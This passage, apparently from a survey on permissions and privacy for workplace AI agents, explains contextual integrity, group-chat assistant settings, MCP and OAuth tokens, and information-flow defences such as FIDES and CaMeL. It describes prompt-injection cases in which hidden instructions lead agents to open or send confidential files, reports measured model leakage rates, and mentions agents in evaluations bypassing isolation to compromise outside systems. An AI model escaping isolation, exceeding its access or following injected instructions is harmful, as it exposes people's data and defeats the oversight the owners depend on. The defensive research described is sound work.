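The recipients may also be unknown when the assistant writes the text. Ana might ask for a summary first and decide later who should get it. A program can handle this if it records which documents went into the draft and repeats the check whenever Ana adds a recipient. The program can't do much once Ben forwards the email from his own account. Shared documents are harder because their readers can change after the text is written. If Ana adds Chloe to the plan next month, Chloe gets every sentence the assistant took from the forecast,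 unless the sharing program also checks the record of which documents were used.

In other cases the rule is too loose. Suppose the holiday calendar lists Chloe as away for an operation. Because all three may read the calendar, the assistant could mention the operation in a group email about a late delivery and still pass every check.

### Does the flow suit its context?

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum formulated in 2004, handles these cases better. It judges each flow of information by the norms of the setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five parameters of a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is passed on). All five have to fit those norms. If Chloe applies for a mortgage and asks Ana to confirm her salary to the bank, Ana should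 tell the bank but not Ben. An ACL treats Ben and the bank alike, because neither can open the salary table.

Several recent experiments measure how well language models make such judgements. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an assistant searched a user's emails, chats and files and then wrote to someone else. Each task normally had four items the recipient needed and four they shouldn't see. The table shows results for three of the nine models.

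| Model | Sensitive items revealed | Tasks with at least one revealed | Necessary items included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

Models that included more of the necessary items tended to reveal more of the sensitive ones, though the relationship was loose. GPT-5, for example, was nearly as helpful as Grok-3 but leaked less than half as much. On average across the nine models, about 40% of messages to superiors and 21% of messages to subordinates revealed something sensitive. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

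If the recipients could open none of the user's files, the all-participants rule without consent would score zero in every column. It would leak nothing, but it would also be useless for these ordinary office tasks.

Deciding what to reveal is harder in a group, because the assistant has to consider each fact for each reader. If it knows five private facts about its user, who works in a team with 19 other people, it has 95 such decisions to make. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *MuPPET*, tested this with 562 invented group chats among co-workers. In one comparison, they told each model which people should not receive the private information. GPT-5.5 still revealed it in 27% of group chats, compared with 14% when only one person would see the reply. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23% and 10%. Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the seven models tested to do better in groups, but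 the difference was slight and it leaked in about 60% of cases either way. Existing defences prevented only some of the leaks and made the answers less useful.

These leaks were accidental, but *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied recipients who try to cause them. One earlier defence, which instructed the model to verify consent before sharing anything, leaked only 2% to 3% of protected items under the attacks its designers anticipated. It leaked 44% to 76% when the researchers disguised requests for information so that the model didn't recognise them. They then had code outside the model decide when to check, by inspecting outgoing tool calls. That cut leaks to between 0% and 3.3% across their tests, and the assistant completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences.

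It is also unclear whose norms to apply. *Say Something Else* (2026) cites evidence that people often disagree about what violates privacy, and *Capable but Careless* (2026) warns that judgements may vary between cultures, organisations and users. According to *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), laws are an incomplete guide because they don't always match the norms people live by. Even a recipient's job may not determine whether they should receive the information. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) includes cases in which someone's role makes it legitimate for them to receive the information in another setting but not in the current conversation.

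Contextual integrity better describes what people want from an assistant, but a model's judgement of context is a poor security boundary. A system can still use that judgement if it only narrows what the code permits. For example, code applies the all-participants rule, and the model then leaves Chloe's operation out of the group email even though every recipient is allowed to read about it. When a customer needs a date from a restricted schedule, the model can draft a reply that contains the date and little else, for Ana to approve.

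### What group-chat assistants do

Workplace assistants follow quite different rules when other people will see the answer. The table applies the documented rules of three of them to a question from Ana about the sales forecast. Microsoft offers Copilot in group chats in Teams, its messaging program, as a public preview. Glean's workplace search assistant also answers in Slack, another messaging service, and its *Publishing to Slack* lists four settings, A to D. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, is now in public beta.

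| Assistant | Chat with Ana and Ben | Chat with Ana, Ben and Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Teams | Posts the answer | Shows Ana a private preview, which she approves or rejects |
| Glean, option B | Shows only Ana the answer, which she may post | The same |
| Glean, option C | Leaves the forecast out | Leaves the forecast out |
| Glean, option D | Posts the answer | Posts the answer, so Chloe reads it |
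| Claude Tag, using the channel's own access | Can use the forecast if an administrator has given the channel access to it | The same |

Copilot comes closest to the rule of Bhatt and colleagues, but it lets the asker approve exceptions. It searches with the asker's permissions and posts the answer immediately only if everyone in the chat has access to the sources or the answer comes from the web. This check comes later than Bhatt and colleagues want, because the model has already read the forecast, but Ana can see exactly what she would be releasing before she approves it. Microsoft also requires her approval if an answer may draw on what Copilot remembers about her. Microsoft's *Share an agent from SharePoint in Teams* describes a similar review for agents that customers build on SharePoint sites, after which the group can see who approved the answer.

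None of Glean's settings checks whether everyone in the channel can read a document. Option C uses only content open to the whole organisation, so it withholds the forecast even when everyone present can open it. Only certain administrators and moderators can turn on Option D, which uses everything the asker can read. Glean warns that its answers can reveal sensitive information. Option A keeps the answer private, with no way to post it.

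Some suppliers avoid the hardest case by not answering when outsiders are present. SharePoint agents don't respond in chats that include guests, and Glean's *Manage permissions and security* describes the same restriction for Slack, which customers can't switch off. By default, anyone in a channel with Claude Tag can ask it questions, but Anthropic lets customers limit this to people in their own Claude organisation. In ChatGPT's group chats, which OpenAI began retiring in July 2026, the assistant never used anyone's personal memory, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally*. Workato, which sells software for automating office work, leaves customers to manage the risk. Its *Channel support* warns that whatever its agent retrieves may be visible to everyone in the channel.

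Claude Tag normally ignores the asker's permissions. An administrator gives each channel its own access to files and tools, and Anthropic says everyone there gets the same capability. Someone who can't open a code repository can still ask Claude to read it if the channel has access. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) defends this by arguing that when several people direct one assistant, no single person's permissions are always the right ones. It notes that administrators can limit a channel to what its least-privileged member may see. This would have much the same effect as the all-participants rule, but someone has to update the limits by hand. If Chloe joins a channel that an administrator set up for Ana and Ben, she can ask about the forecast until someone changes the settings.

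Members can also let Claude use their own accounts for a task they request in a channel. Claude asks first, and the member chooses whether to review every result or only those that an automatic check flags as sensitive. Anthropic calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee", and it doesn't test whether the other people in the channel have the same access. Enterprise customers can require review of every result.

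Anthropic also plans an option that lets Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the asker's permissions allow it. That would stop Chloe from asking about the forecast, but as described it would not stop her from reading the answer when Ana asks.

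## Whose permissions does an agent use when it calls a tool?

When an agent requests the salary table from a file store, the store checks the permissions of an account the company has chosen. The agent can use a shared service account, which has the same rights for every user, or act with the rights of the user it is working for. It can also have its own identity, with rights that cover only the current task and never exceed the user's.

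Suppose Ben asks an agent a question about steel sales that it can answer from the forecast alone. Ana asks another agent to check a delivery date in the supplier contract. During that task, Ana's agent reads a message from Ben that contains a hidden instruction to look up other files.

| Arrangement | What Ben's agent can open | What Ana's agent can open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | All five documents | All five documents |
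| The user's own rights | Calendar, forecast, playbook | All five documents |
| Separate identity, limited to the task | Forecast | Contract |

The middle column shows what Ben can get by asking, and the last column shows what he can reach through his hidden instruction. When an agent uses the rights of the person it's working for, Ben can't get the salary table by asking for it, but he could still trick Ana's agent into opening it.

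### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The deputy was a compiler that had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

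The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and nothing in the request showed which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries the right to use it. Instead of just naming the billing file, the user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for it, which they didn't have.

An agent that uses a shared service account is in the same position as the compiler. If Ben asks the agent what Chloe earns, the file store receives a request from an account that is allowed to read the salary table. Nothing in the request identifies Ben, and the file store's log will record only that the agent opened the file.

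Companies use shared accounts because a shared account needs only one credential and works when nobody is signed in. Some programs need one, such as the program that builds a retrieval index, which has to read everything. A filter later checks each passage against the asker's permissions. An agent with a shared account needs a similar check in front of every tool, because a single tool without one can expose the salary table. Without those checks, the account should be able to read only what every user may read, which in the small company is the holiday calendar.

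### From sign-in to the file

The usual way to give an agent a user's rights is OAuth, a standard that lets people grant a program limited access to their data without giving it their password. Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, builds on a draft of OAuth 2.1. An MCP server offers tools or data, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's program that calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the version of 28 July, sets out the process. If Ben's agent needs the forecast from a file server, it works like this:

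1. The client asks the server for the file without a token. The server refuses, tells the client how to find the authorization server that issues its tokens, and should also name the scope required. A scope is a category of permission, such as "read files".
2. The client opens a browser window, where Ben signs in and approves the request.
3. The authorization server sends back a temporary code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must also present a secret that it created at the start, so nobody else can use the code.
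4. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the file server.
5. The file server checks that the token is valid, hasn't expired, covers the required scope and was meant for this server. It then has to check whether Ben is on the forecast's ACL.

The last check is easy to leave out because the token already looks like permission. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a common mistake is for a server to treat the scopes in a token as sufficient and run no authorization check of its own. If the file server did that, Ben's permission to "read files" would be enough to open the salary table.

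The token's limits also reduce the damage if someone steals it. The client has to name the server it wants to use, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't set a maximum lifetime. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment will work for another half an hour on average. The program around the model should hold the token and keep it out of the prompt, where a hidden instruction could get the model to reveal it.

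The time limit gives less protection during long tasks, because a client may receive a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking Ben again. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that agents may keep working long after the user's first interaction, which makes refresh tokens more important. If Ben leaves the company, someone has to cancel the refresh token as well as his password.

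MCP also makes authorization optional. Servers that communicate directly with the client on the same computer are supposed to take credentials from their environment, such as a key in a settings file, instead of using this process. The agent then has all the rights attached to that key, which may be far greater than Ben's if an administrator created it.

### When the server needs another service

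The file server may need to fetch the forecast from SharePoint. MCP forbids it from forwarding the token it received from Ben's client to SharePoint or any other service, although that would be the easiest method. The server must also reject tokens meant for another service.

One reason for the ban is that if SharePoint accepted forwarded tokens, its logs could attribute a request to the wrong program. A client could also take its token straight to SharePoint and bypass any limits the file server applies. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others.

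The file server therefore needs a second token for SharePoint, which it can get through token exchange, an OAuth standard from 2020. The file server presents Ben's token to an authorization server and receives a new token that can identify both Ben, as the person whose rights apply, and the file server, as the program acting for him. SharePoint can then check Ben against the ACL and record which program made the request. The standard distinguishes this from impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Ben and doesn't show that a program was involved.

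MCP doesn't list token exchange among the standards it builds on. It requires a separate token for the second service but doesn't specify whose rights that token must carry. The file server could therefore check Ben's token and then use a shared service account to read SharePoint. SharePoint would no longer be checking Ben's permissions, so the file server would have to. MCP does require servers to take all necessary steps to keep data from unauthorised people, but it doesn't specify how.

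MCP's guidance also warns that a version of the confused deputy problem can arise in the consent process. Some MCP servers act as go-betweens and use one fixed identity with an outside service, whichever client is calling. After Ana has approved the go-between once, the outside service may store her approval and not ask her again. An attacker's client can exploit that approval to gain access as Ana. To prevent this, the go-between must ask Ana to approve each new client before contacting the outside service.

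A server can also expose one user's work to another, even when both have signed in correctly. Many servers give each user's unfinished work a reference, such as a workflow number, which the client sends back with its next request. If the server looks up the work without checking who owns it, anyone with the reference can open it. MCP's guidance recommends storing the reference with the user's identity from the verified token and rejecting requests from anyone else who uses it.

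In June 2025 Asana, the project management software company, warned customers that a bug in its MCP server could have exposed some of their data to users at other organisations. It took the server offline while it fixed the bug. Customers could not have prevented such exposure by granting their own agents fewer permissions, because the separation between companies' data depended on Asana's code.

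### Why scopes are coarser than ACLs

A scope usually covers a kind of action, while an ACL covers one document. The small company needs 15 decisions to record which of three people may read which of five documents, and a token with the scope "read files" contains none of those decisions. A company with 100,000 documents couldn't sensibly list them all in a token, and the list would be out of date as soon as someone changed an ACL.

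The two checks work together. If S is the set of documents that a scope covers and D_u is the set that user u may read, the agent can open

S ∩ D_u.

With the "read files" scope, Ben's agent can read three documents and Ana's can read five. The scope keeps both agents from deleting files or sending email, but it doesn't limit Ana's agent to the contract.

Scopes also tend to grow as an agent works. When a client needs a permission that its token lacks, MCP tells it to request a new token with the old scopes and the new ones together. Suppose Ana's agent reads a file, then sends an email, and finally changes a calendar entry. It requests

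{read files}, then {read files, send email}, then {read files, send email, edit calendar}.

This saves Ana from approving the same permission twice. But if the agent next opens a web page with a hidden instruction, the agent can still send email and read files, even if reading the page requires neither. Accumulating scopes this way makes it harder to limit an agent to its current task. A company can counter this by starting each task with a new token that has only the scopes the task needs, but users then have to approve permissions more often.

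A single careless server setting can give every agent more access than it needs, starting with the first token. If a server doesn't name the scope it requires, the client requests every scope that the server advertises. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but Model Context Protocol describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

### Rights for one task

A separate identity for the agent allows tighter limits. Write D_a for the documents that the company ever lets this agent read and D_t for those that the current task requires. For user u, the agent may then open only

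D_u ∩ D_a ∩ D_t.

If the company keeps all pay records out of D_a, the agent can't open the salary table even for Ana. If the company leaves D_u out of the permission check, the agent works like a shared service account. Claude Tag's channel permissions work this way by default, giving everyone in the channel the same access.

Determining D_t is the difficult part. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare agents with phone apps in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. An app's developer knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's task doesn't exist until the user types it. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have no other access to GitLab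 or to the user's browser session.

A policy for Ana's contract question might have two rules, which ordinary code would check before each tool call:

- Read a file only if it is the supplier contract.
- Send a message only if Ana is the sole recipient.

If Ben's hidden instruction now gets the model to request the salary table, the code blocks the request, even though Ana's token would give access to the table. The policy works without detecting that the instruction is an attack, and it works equally well if the model makes a mistake.

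Writing these rules by hand for every question is impractical, but a model can propose them from Ana's request. This is safest before the agent has read anything else, because outside text could influence the proposal. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an authorised person or developer should set the policy, and that outside content should not be able to expand it on its own. The paper also recommends formally checking that generated rules enforce the intended limits, but acknowledges that turning a vague request into exact rules is an unsolved problem.

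An agent's task often requires more access than anyone could foresee. The contract may give the delivery dates in an annex that the policy doesn't allow the agent to open. The agent can stop, or it can ask Ana for permission, which she may give without much thought. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same difficulty when the user asks for a summary after the GitLab comment. The agent could start again with an empty context and a new policy, which is secure but loses its earlier work. If it keeps the context, the system has to extend the agent's rights when the context already contains untrusted text.

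The rules also have to apply to meaningful actions, such as posting a comment. An agent that controls a browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking at a certain point on the screen is useless. Christodorescu and colleagues cite ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the web requests those clicks cause. A request to post a comment on issue 745 is the same however the agent moved the mouse.

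The experiments by Shim and colleagues somewhat support checking tool calls outside the model. However, they tested whether information suited its recipient, not whether a system could work out the right file permissions for each new task.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks and identifies excessive privileges as a factor in at least six, which suggests that tighter permissions could have helped in those cases. In one, hidden instructions in a document or website could enter the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. The app could contact any server, whether or not the user's request required it. But the paper also found an uncontrolled flow of information in all eleven attacks. If Ana asks the agent to read the contract and email Ben, a task policy will allow both actions, so the system also needs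 labels that stay with the data after the agent reads it.

### Handing work to another agent

Agents increasingly divide tasks among other agents. Suppose Ana asks for a comparison of the contract and the forecast. The first agent may read both files and send her the result. It gives a second agent the job of finding the steel prices in the contract. The second agent needs only that file and has no reason to send email. If r₀ is the set of actions allowed to the first agent, r₁ the set allowed to the second, and so on, rights should shrink or stay the same at each step:

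r₀ ⊇ r₁ ⊇ r₂ ⊇ …

If a hidden instruction in the contract misleads the second agent, that agent still can't open the forecast or email anyone. It can at most send a misleading answer back to the first agent, whose tool calls still have to pass the policy.

The rule is harder to apply when the second agent already has its own permissions. For example, Ben's sales agent might request the team's total pay from a finance agent that is allowed to read the salary table. The finance agent might trust the request because it comes from another company agent, which would make it a confused deputy again. It should check Ben's permissions, so every request in the chain has to include Ben's identity.

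Token exchange can record such a chain, with Ben as the user, the finance agent as the current actor and the sales agent as an earlier one. Under the standard, only the user and the current actor count in an access decision, and earlier actors are listed just for information. The record helps investigators but doesn't reduce anyone's rights by itself, so the authorization server has to issue a narrower token at each step.

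Narrow tokens also depend on agents having no other way to reach each other's systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident at OpenAI in which agents in internal evaluations bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Letting the company decide instead of each user

In the standard Model Context Protocol (MCP) process, each employee approves each server separately. MCP's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff sign-ins. An administrator decides which servers employees may connect to, and employees sign in once without seeing a consent screen for each server. InfoQ (2026) reports that the MCP team has declared the extension stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft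 and the sign-in software supplier Okta have adopted it.

The identity provider issues a short-lived signed statement instead of asking Ben. According to WorkOS, another supplier of sign-in software, the statement means that a certain user at a certain company may let a certain client reach a certain server, with the scopes listed. The statement isn't an access token. In the version that Anthropic documents for Claude, the server's authorization server checks the statement's issuer, signature, intended recipient and expiry time before it gives Claude an access token for the tool call. The format of the statement was still a draft standard in May 2026.

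Central approval is probably an improvement in most companies, because people readily approve repeated requests. It also gives administrators one place to withdraw access. But an administrator's mistake affects everyone at once, and Ben may no longer notice when an agent gains access to his files. The extension controls only which servers an agent can reach on Ben's behalf, so the file server still has to check the forecast's ACL.

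### Practice and official guidance in late 2026

Many companies have given agents authority faster than they have learned to supervise them. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said their organisation now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI accessed their systems and data, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took.

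Three in four organisations had experienced at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and about a quarter reported an agent getting into data it shouldn't have seen. Yet an explicit definition of what an agent may do ranked last when respondents chose their two main controls, with about a quarter selecting it. The article's commentary comes from a vice-president at Illumio, which sells security tools for limiting connections between systems, so the findings suit its business. The answers are also self-reported, and "warning sign" could cover minor events. The gap between 84% and 49% is more convincing, because the same people gave both answers.

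Official guidance specific to agents is at an early stage. NIST argues that organisations should give agents their own identifiers, credentials and rights, and tie these to the person or system operating them. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project to demonstrate this with existing standards, including OAuth and MCP (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The project would link each agent's actions to both the agent and the person who authorised them. It covers agents inside companies but excludes retrieval-augmented generation and agents from untrusted outside sources.

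*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November, reports that the proposal received more than 600 formal responses, but still calls the demonstration project "planned". NIST has moved faster on the credentials themselves, finalising guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens in September (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the guidelines as covering how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged that the US government doesn't yet have a shared way to identify agents across its agencies.

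Booth and colleagues asked the public how to set an agent's minimum rights when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. Denning's join answers the second question for reader sets, but only if the system has tracked which documents the agent used.

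## How can labels follow data through an agent's work?

Limiting which files an agent can open doesn't control where it sends their contents, so the program around the model also has to track what the agent has read.

### A label for the whole conversation

Under information-flow control, every tool result in the agent loop arrives with a label. The program adds the result to the conversation and updates the conversation's own label, the context label:

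context label ← context label ⊕ label of the new result,

where ⊕ is the join, which for reader sets is the intersection. Whatever the model produces next gets the context label too.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to compare the forecast with the contract and email Ben a summary.

| Step | Who may read the new text | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana types her request | Ana, Ben, Chloe | {Ana, Ben, Chloe} |
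| The agent reads the forecast | Ana, Ben | {Ana, Ben} |
| The agent reads the contract | Ana, Chloe | {Ana} |
| The agent tries to email Ben | | {Ana}, so the code stops the email |

The check doesn't depend on what the email contains, so at this point the code would also stop a one-line message about lunch. If the agent had written to Ben earlier, when it had read only the forecast, the code would have allowed the email.

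This check lets the model read data before the program has identified the recipients, which Bhatt and colleagues' rule for email assistants doesn't allow. The agent can use the contract to advise Ana but can't pass it on to Ben.

### Trusted and untrusted data

Reader sets limit who can receive data, but they don't stop a hidden instruction from making an agent delete the holiday calendar. Information-flow systems therefore add an integrity label that marks data as trusted or untrusted. Combined data is trusted only if every part is, so once an agent reads a public web page or an email from a stranger, its whole context becomes untrusted.

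A policy can then forbid consequential actions, such as paying a bill or changing a password, whenever the context is untrusted. The policy doesn't have to recognise a prompt injection, because it treats any untrusted text as if it might contain one.

Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules. Under the trust rule, an agent may take an action only if trusted data alone led to it. Under the reader rule, an agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The table shows how both rules apply to an email from Ana's agent to Ben.

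| What the agent has read | Context label | Trust rule | Reader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and contract | Trusted, {Ana} | Passes | Fails |
| Forecast and a web page | Untrusted, {Ana, Ben} | Fails | Passes |
| Contract and a web page | Untrusted, {Ana, Chloe} | Fails | Fails |

If the company requires both rules, the code stops all three emails. If it accepts either one, the code stops only the last. Security researchers call the looser option robust declassification. They reason that if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send, the user probably intended it.

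The looser option makes sense as a defense against prompt injection, but it doesn't enforce an ACL. In the first row, it lets Ben receive information from the contract because Ana asked for the email, even though she may not have noticed that he can't open the contract. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* includes a sample policy for Teams that works this way. It allows any post from a trusted context, and checks whether everyone in the channel may read the text only when the context is untrusted. A company that wants labels to enforce its reader lists has to apply the reader rule even when the context is trusted.

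### How FIDES keeps text away from the planner

The trust rule soon becomes restrictive, because an agent that has opened one email from outside can't take a consequential action for the rest of the conversation. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids much of this restriction by not showing the model the email.

In FIDES, the planner is the part of the agent that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. A basic planner adds every tool result to the conversation. The FIDES planner first compares the result's label with the context label. If the result would make the context label stricter, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can do this for each field separately, so the model might see an email's date but not its body.

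Suppose Ana asks the agent to send Chloe a summary of the steel supplier's latest email.

1. The agent fetches the email. Its body is untrusted, so the program stores it as "email_1", and the model sees only that name.
2. The model asks a second model to summarise "email_1". The second model has no tools. The program stores its answer as "summary_1", which is also untrusted.
3. The model calls the email tool with Chloe as the recipient and "summary_1" as the body. The program then replaces the name with the text.

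The context is still trusted in the third step, because the planning model hasn't read anything the supplier wrote. A hidden instruction in the supplier's email could spoil the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient or make the agent open the salary table. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern.

Variables also let the policy apply different rules to different parts of a tool call. For example, it can require that trusted data determined the recipient while allowing untrusted data in the body.

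Some tasks require the planner to know what a text contains, such as adding a meeting to Ana's calendar only if the supplier proposed one. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to a fixed format, such as true or false or one item from a list, and reveal only that answer to the planner. The software that runs the second model enforces the format, so a hidden instruction could produce a wrong answer but not a new instruction. The agent can then have the second model extract the date and time into another variable and pass that to the calendar.

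The label records the format as well as the source. Costa and colleagues order formats by how much information they can carry:

true or false → choice from a list → free text.

A policy can accept an untrusted true-or-false answer where it would reject an untrusted paragraph. A true-or-false answer carries one bit, and a choice among eight options carries three. But these bits add up over a long task, and 20 true-or-false answers can distinguish about a million cases.

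If a fixed format isn't enough, the agent can read the whole variable. The context label then becomes stricter, as it would with a basic planner.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and a set of prompt injections. They used a simplified version that didn't use fixed formats and hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential.

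No injection succeeded with the policies on. With them off, 152 succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES with policies, but the researchers inspected and rejected all three. They rejected such cases when, for example, the policy had blocked the attack's tool call or had allowed an action because it leaked nothing.

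The perfect score depends partly on how the researchers assigned the labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from.

The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
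|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Basic, with policies | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, no policies | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, with policies | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed more tasks than a basic planner that also had to obey the policies. Its completion rate was 8 percentage points higher with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1. With policies enforced, FIDES's rate was still below that of an unprotected agent, by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 points with o1.

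With the policies off, o1 lost only 6.3 points from the extra work of handling variables. GPT-4o lost 23.7 points, and it often confused variable names or failed to use the second model when it should have.

Many of the remaining failures occurred because the policies worked as intended. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule forbids. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the agent had to read some of the data before it could choose its next step, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

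### Do newer models change the picture?

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), also at Microsoft, ran FIDES on later models and counted how often a person would have to approve an action. The plain agent had to ask before every consequential action, while the others had to ask only when an action would break a policy. These are the results with GPT-5.

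| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Plain agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% |

FIDES kept a similar lead over the plain agent with labels on all four models tested, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, completing 11 to 15 percentage points more tasks without approvals. Prudentia, the researchers' own system, improved much more with better models. It is a version of FIDES that tells the model which policy applies to each tool and what the current label is, so that the model can plan around the rules. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks and FIDES 50.3%, but with GPT-5 Prudentia was almost 16 points ahead.

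With GPT-4o, the extra model calls made FIDES 1.6 to 4.3 times as expensive per task as the plain agent with labels, but a task still cost only 1.5 to 3.3 cents.

Most recently, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6.2 Sol in *FLOWSH*, which applies labels to a shell, the tool that lets an agent run commands and programs on a computer. A program can read a file and send it somewhere without the text entering the model's context, so tracking only the context's label would miss the transfer. FLOWSH tracks which files each command opens and which servers it contacts, and joins their labels. It checks each network request before it goes out, and holds back file changes until the command has finished and passed the policy check.

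The researchers wrote 17 office tasks and ran each three times. Without approvals, the agent completed 58.8% of the runs with FLOWSH and 94.1% with no real restrictions. The failures were all in one group:

- When the data was all trusted or all public, FLOWSH completed 24 of 24 runs.
- When a task combined untrusted data with confidential data, it completed 6 of 27.

With a person to approve the blocked actions, the second figure rose to 21 of 27.

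A stronger model probably can't remove this drawback, because the policy forbids a step that the task requires. The perfect score in the first group also depends on the looser policy, which lets confidential data out if the context is trusted. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter policy might require more approvals and result in fewer completed tasks.

The security test of FLOWSH was harsher than AgentDojo's because it assumed that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote once a malicious text reached it. All 51 attacks succeeded against the unrestricted agent, and none of 40 succeeded against FLOWSH. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer with FLOWSH than with the unrestricted agent.

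### CaMeL writes the program first

FIDES lets the model choose each step after the previous one. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the model write the whole plan before it reads any untrusted data. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from an untrusted text, it calls a second model that has no tools, as in FIDES.

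Suppose Ana asks the agent to find Ben's address in the sales channel and tell him about a meeting. The program would have three steps:

1. Read the messages in the channel.
2. Have the second model extract Ben's address from them.
3. Send the message to that address.

A malicious post in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the program is already written, but it can still make the second model return the attacker's address. CaMeL guards against this by tagging each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags. If the policy requires a trusted source for the recipient, the interpreter blocks the message, even if the address in the channel really is Ben's.

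CaMeL's program can branch and loop, but data the agent reads can't add new steps to it. If Ana asks the agent to do whatever is on her to-do list, CaMeL can't write the program without seeing the list. FIDES can read the list and continue with a stricter label, which may block some of the tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues cite the original papers on both systems for a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks on AgentDojo. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it gives the protected agent no approvals but lets the unprotected agent act as if it had unlimited approvals.

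CaMeL works with any model, since it adds a layer around the model instead of changing it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this as an advantage over defences that need access to the model's internals. But it criticises the choice of Python, arguing that features such as exceptions, which can divert a program to another step, make it hard to prove strong guarantees about where information flows.

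A complete program can also be checked before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a mathematical model of its possible runs and check it against rules that cover a whole run, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If a run could break a rule, the language model receives that run as a counterexample and rewrites the program. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when the program reached the forbidden step. Other researchers have extended the approach to web browsers and teams of agents, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026).

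### What the guarantee leaves out

Costa and colleagues show that their checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the company's data that differ only in their secret parts, such as Chloe's salary. Let g be the effect that one fixed sequence of tool calls has on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ and d₂ have the same public parts, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public parts.

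So the calls don't copy secret data to a public place. Non-interference is a stronger condition, which the all-documents rule satisfies for fine-tuned models. It would also require that the agent's choice of calls not depend on the secret.

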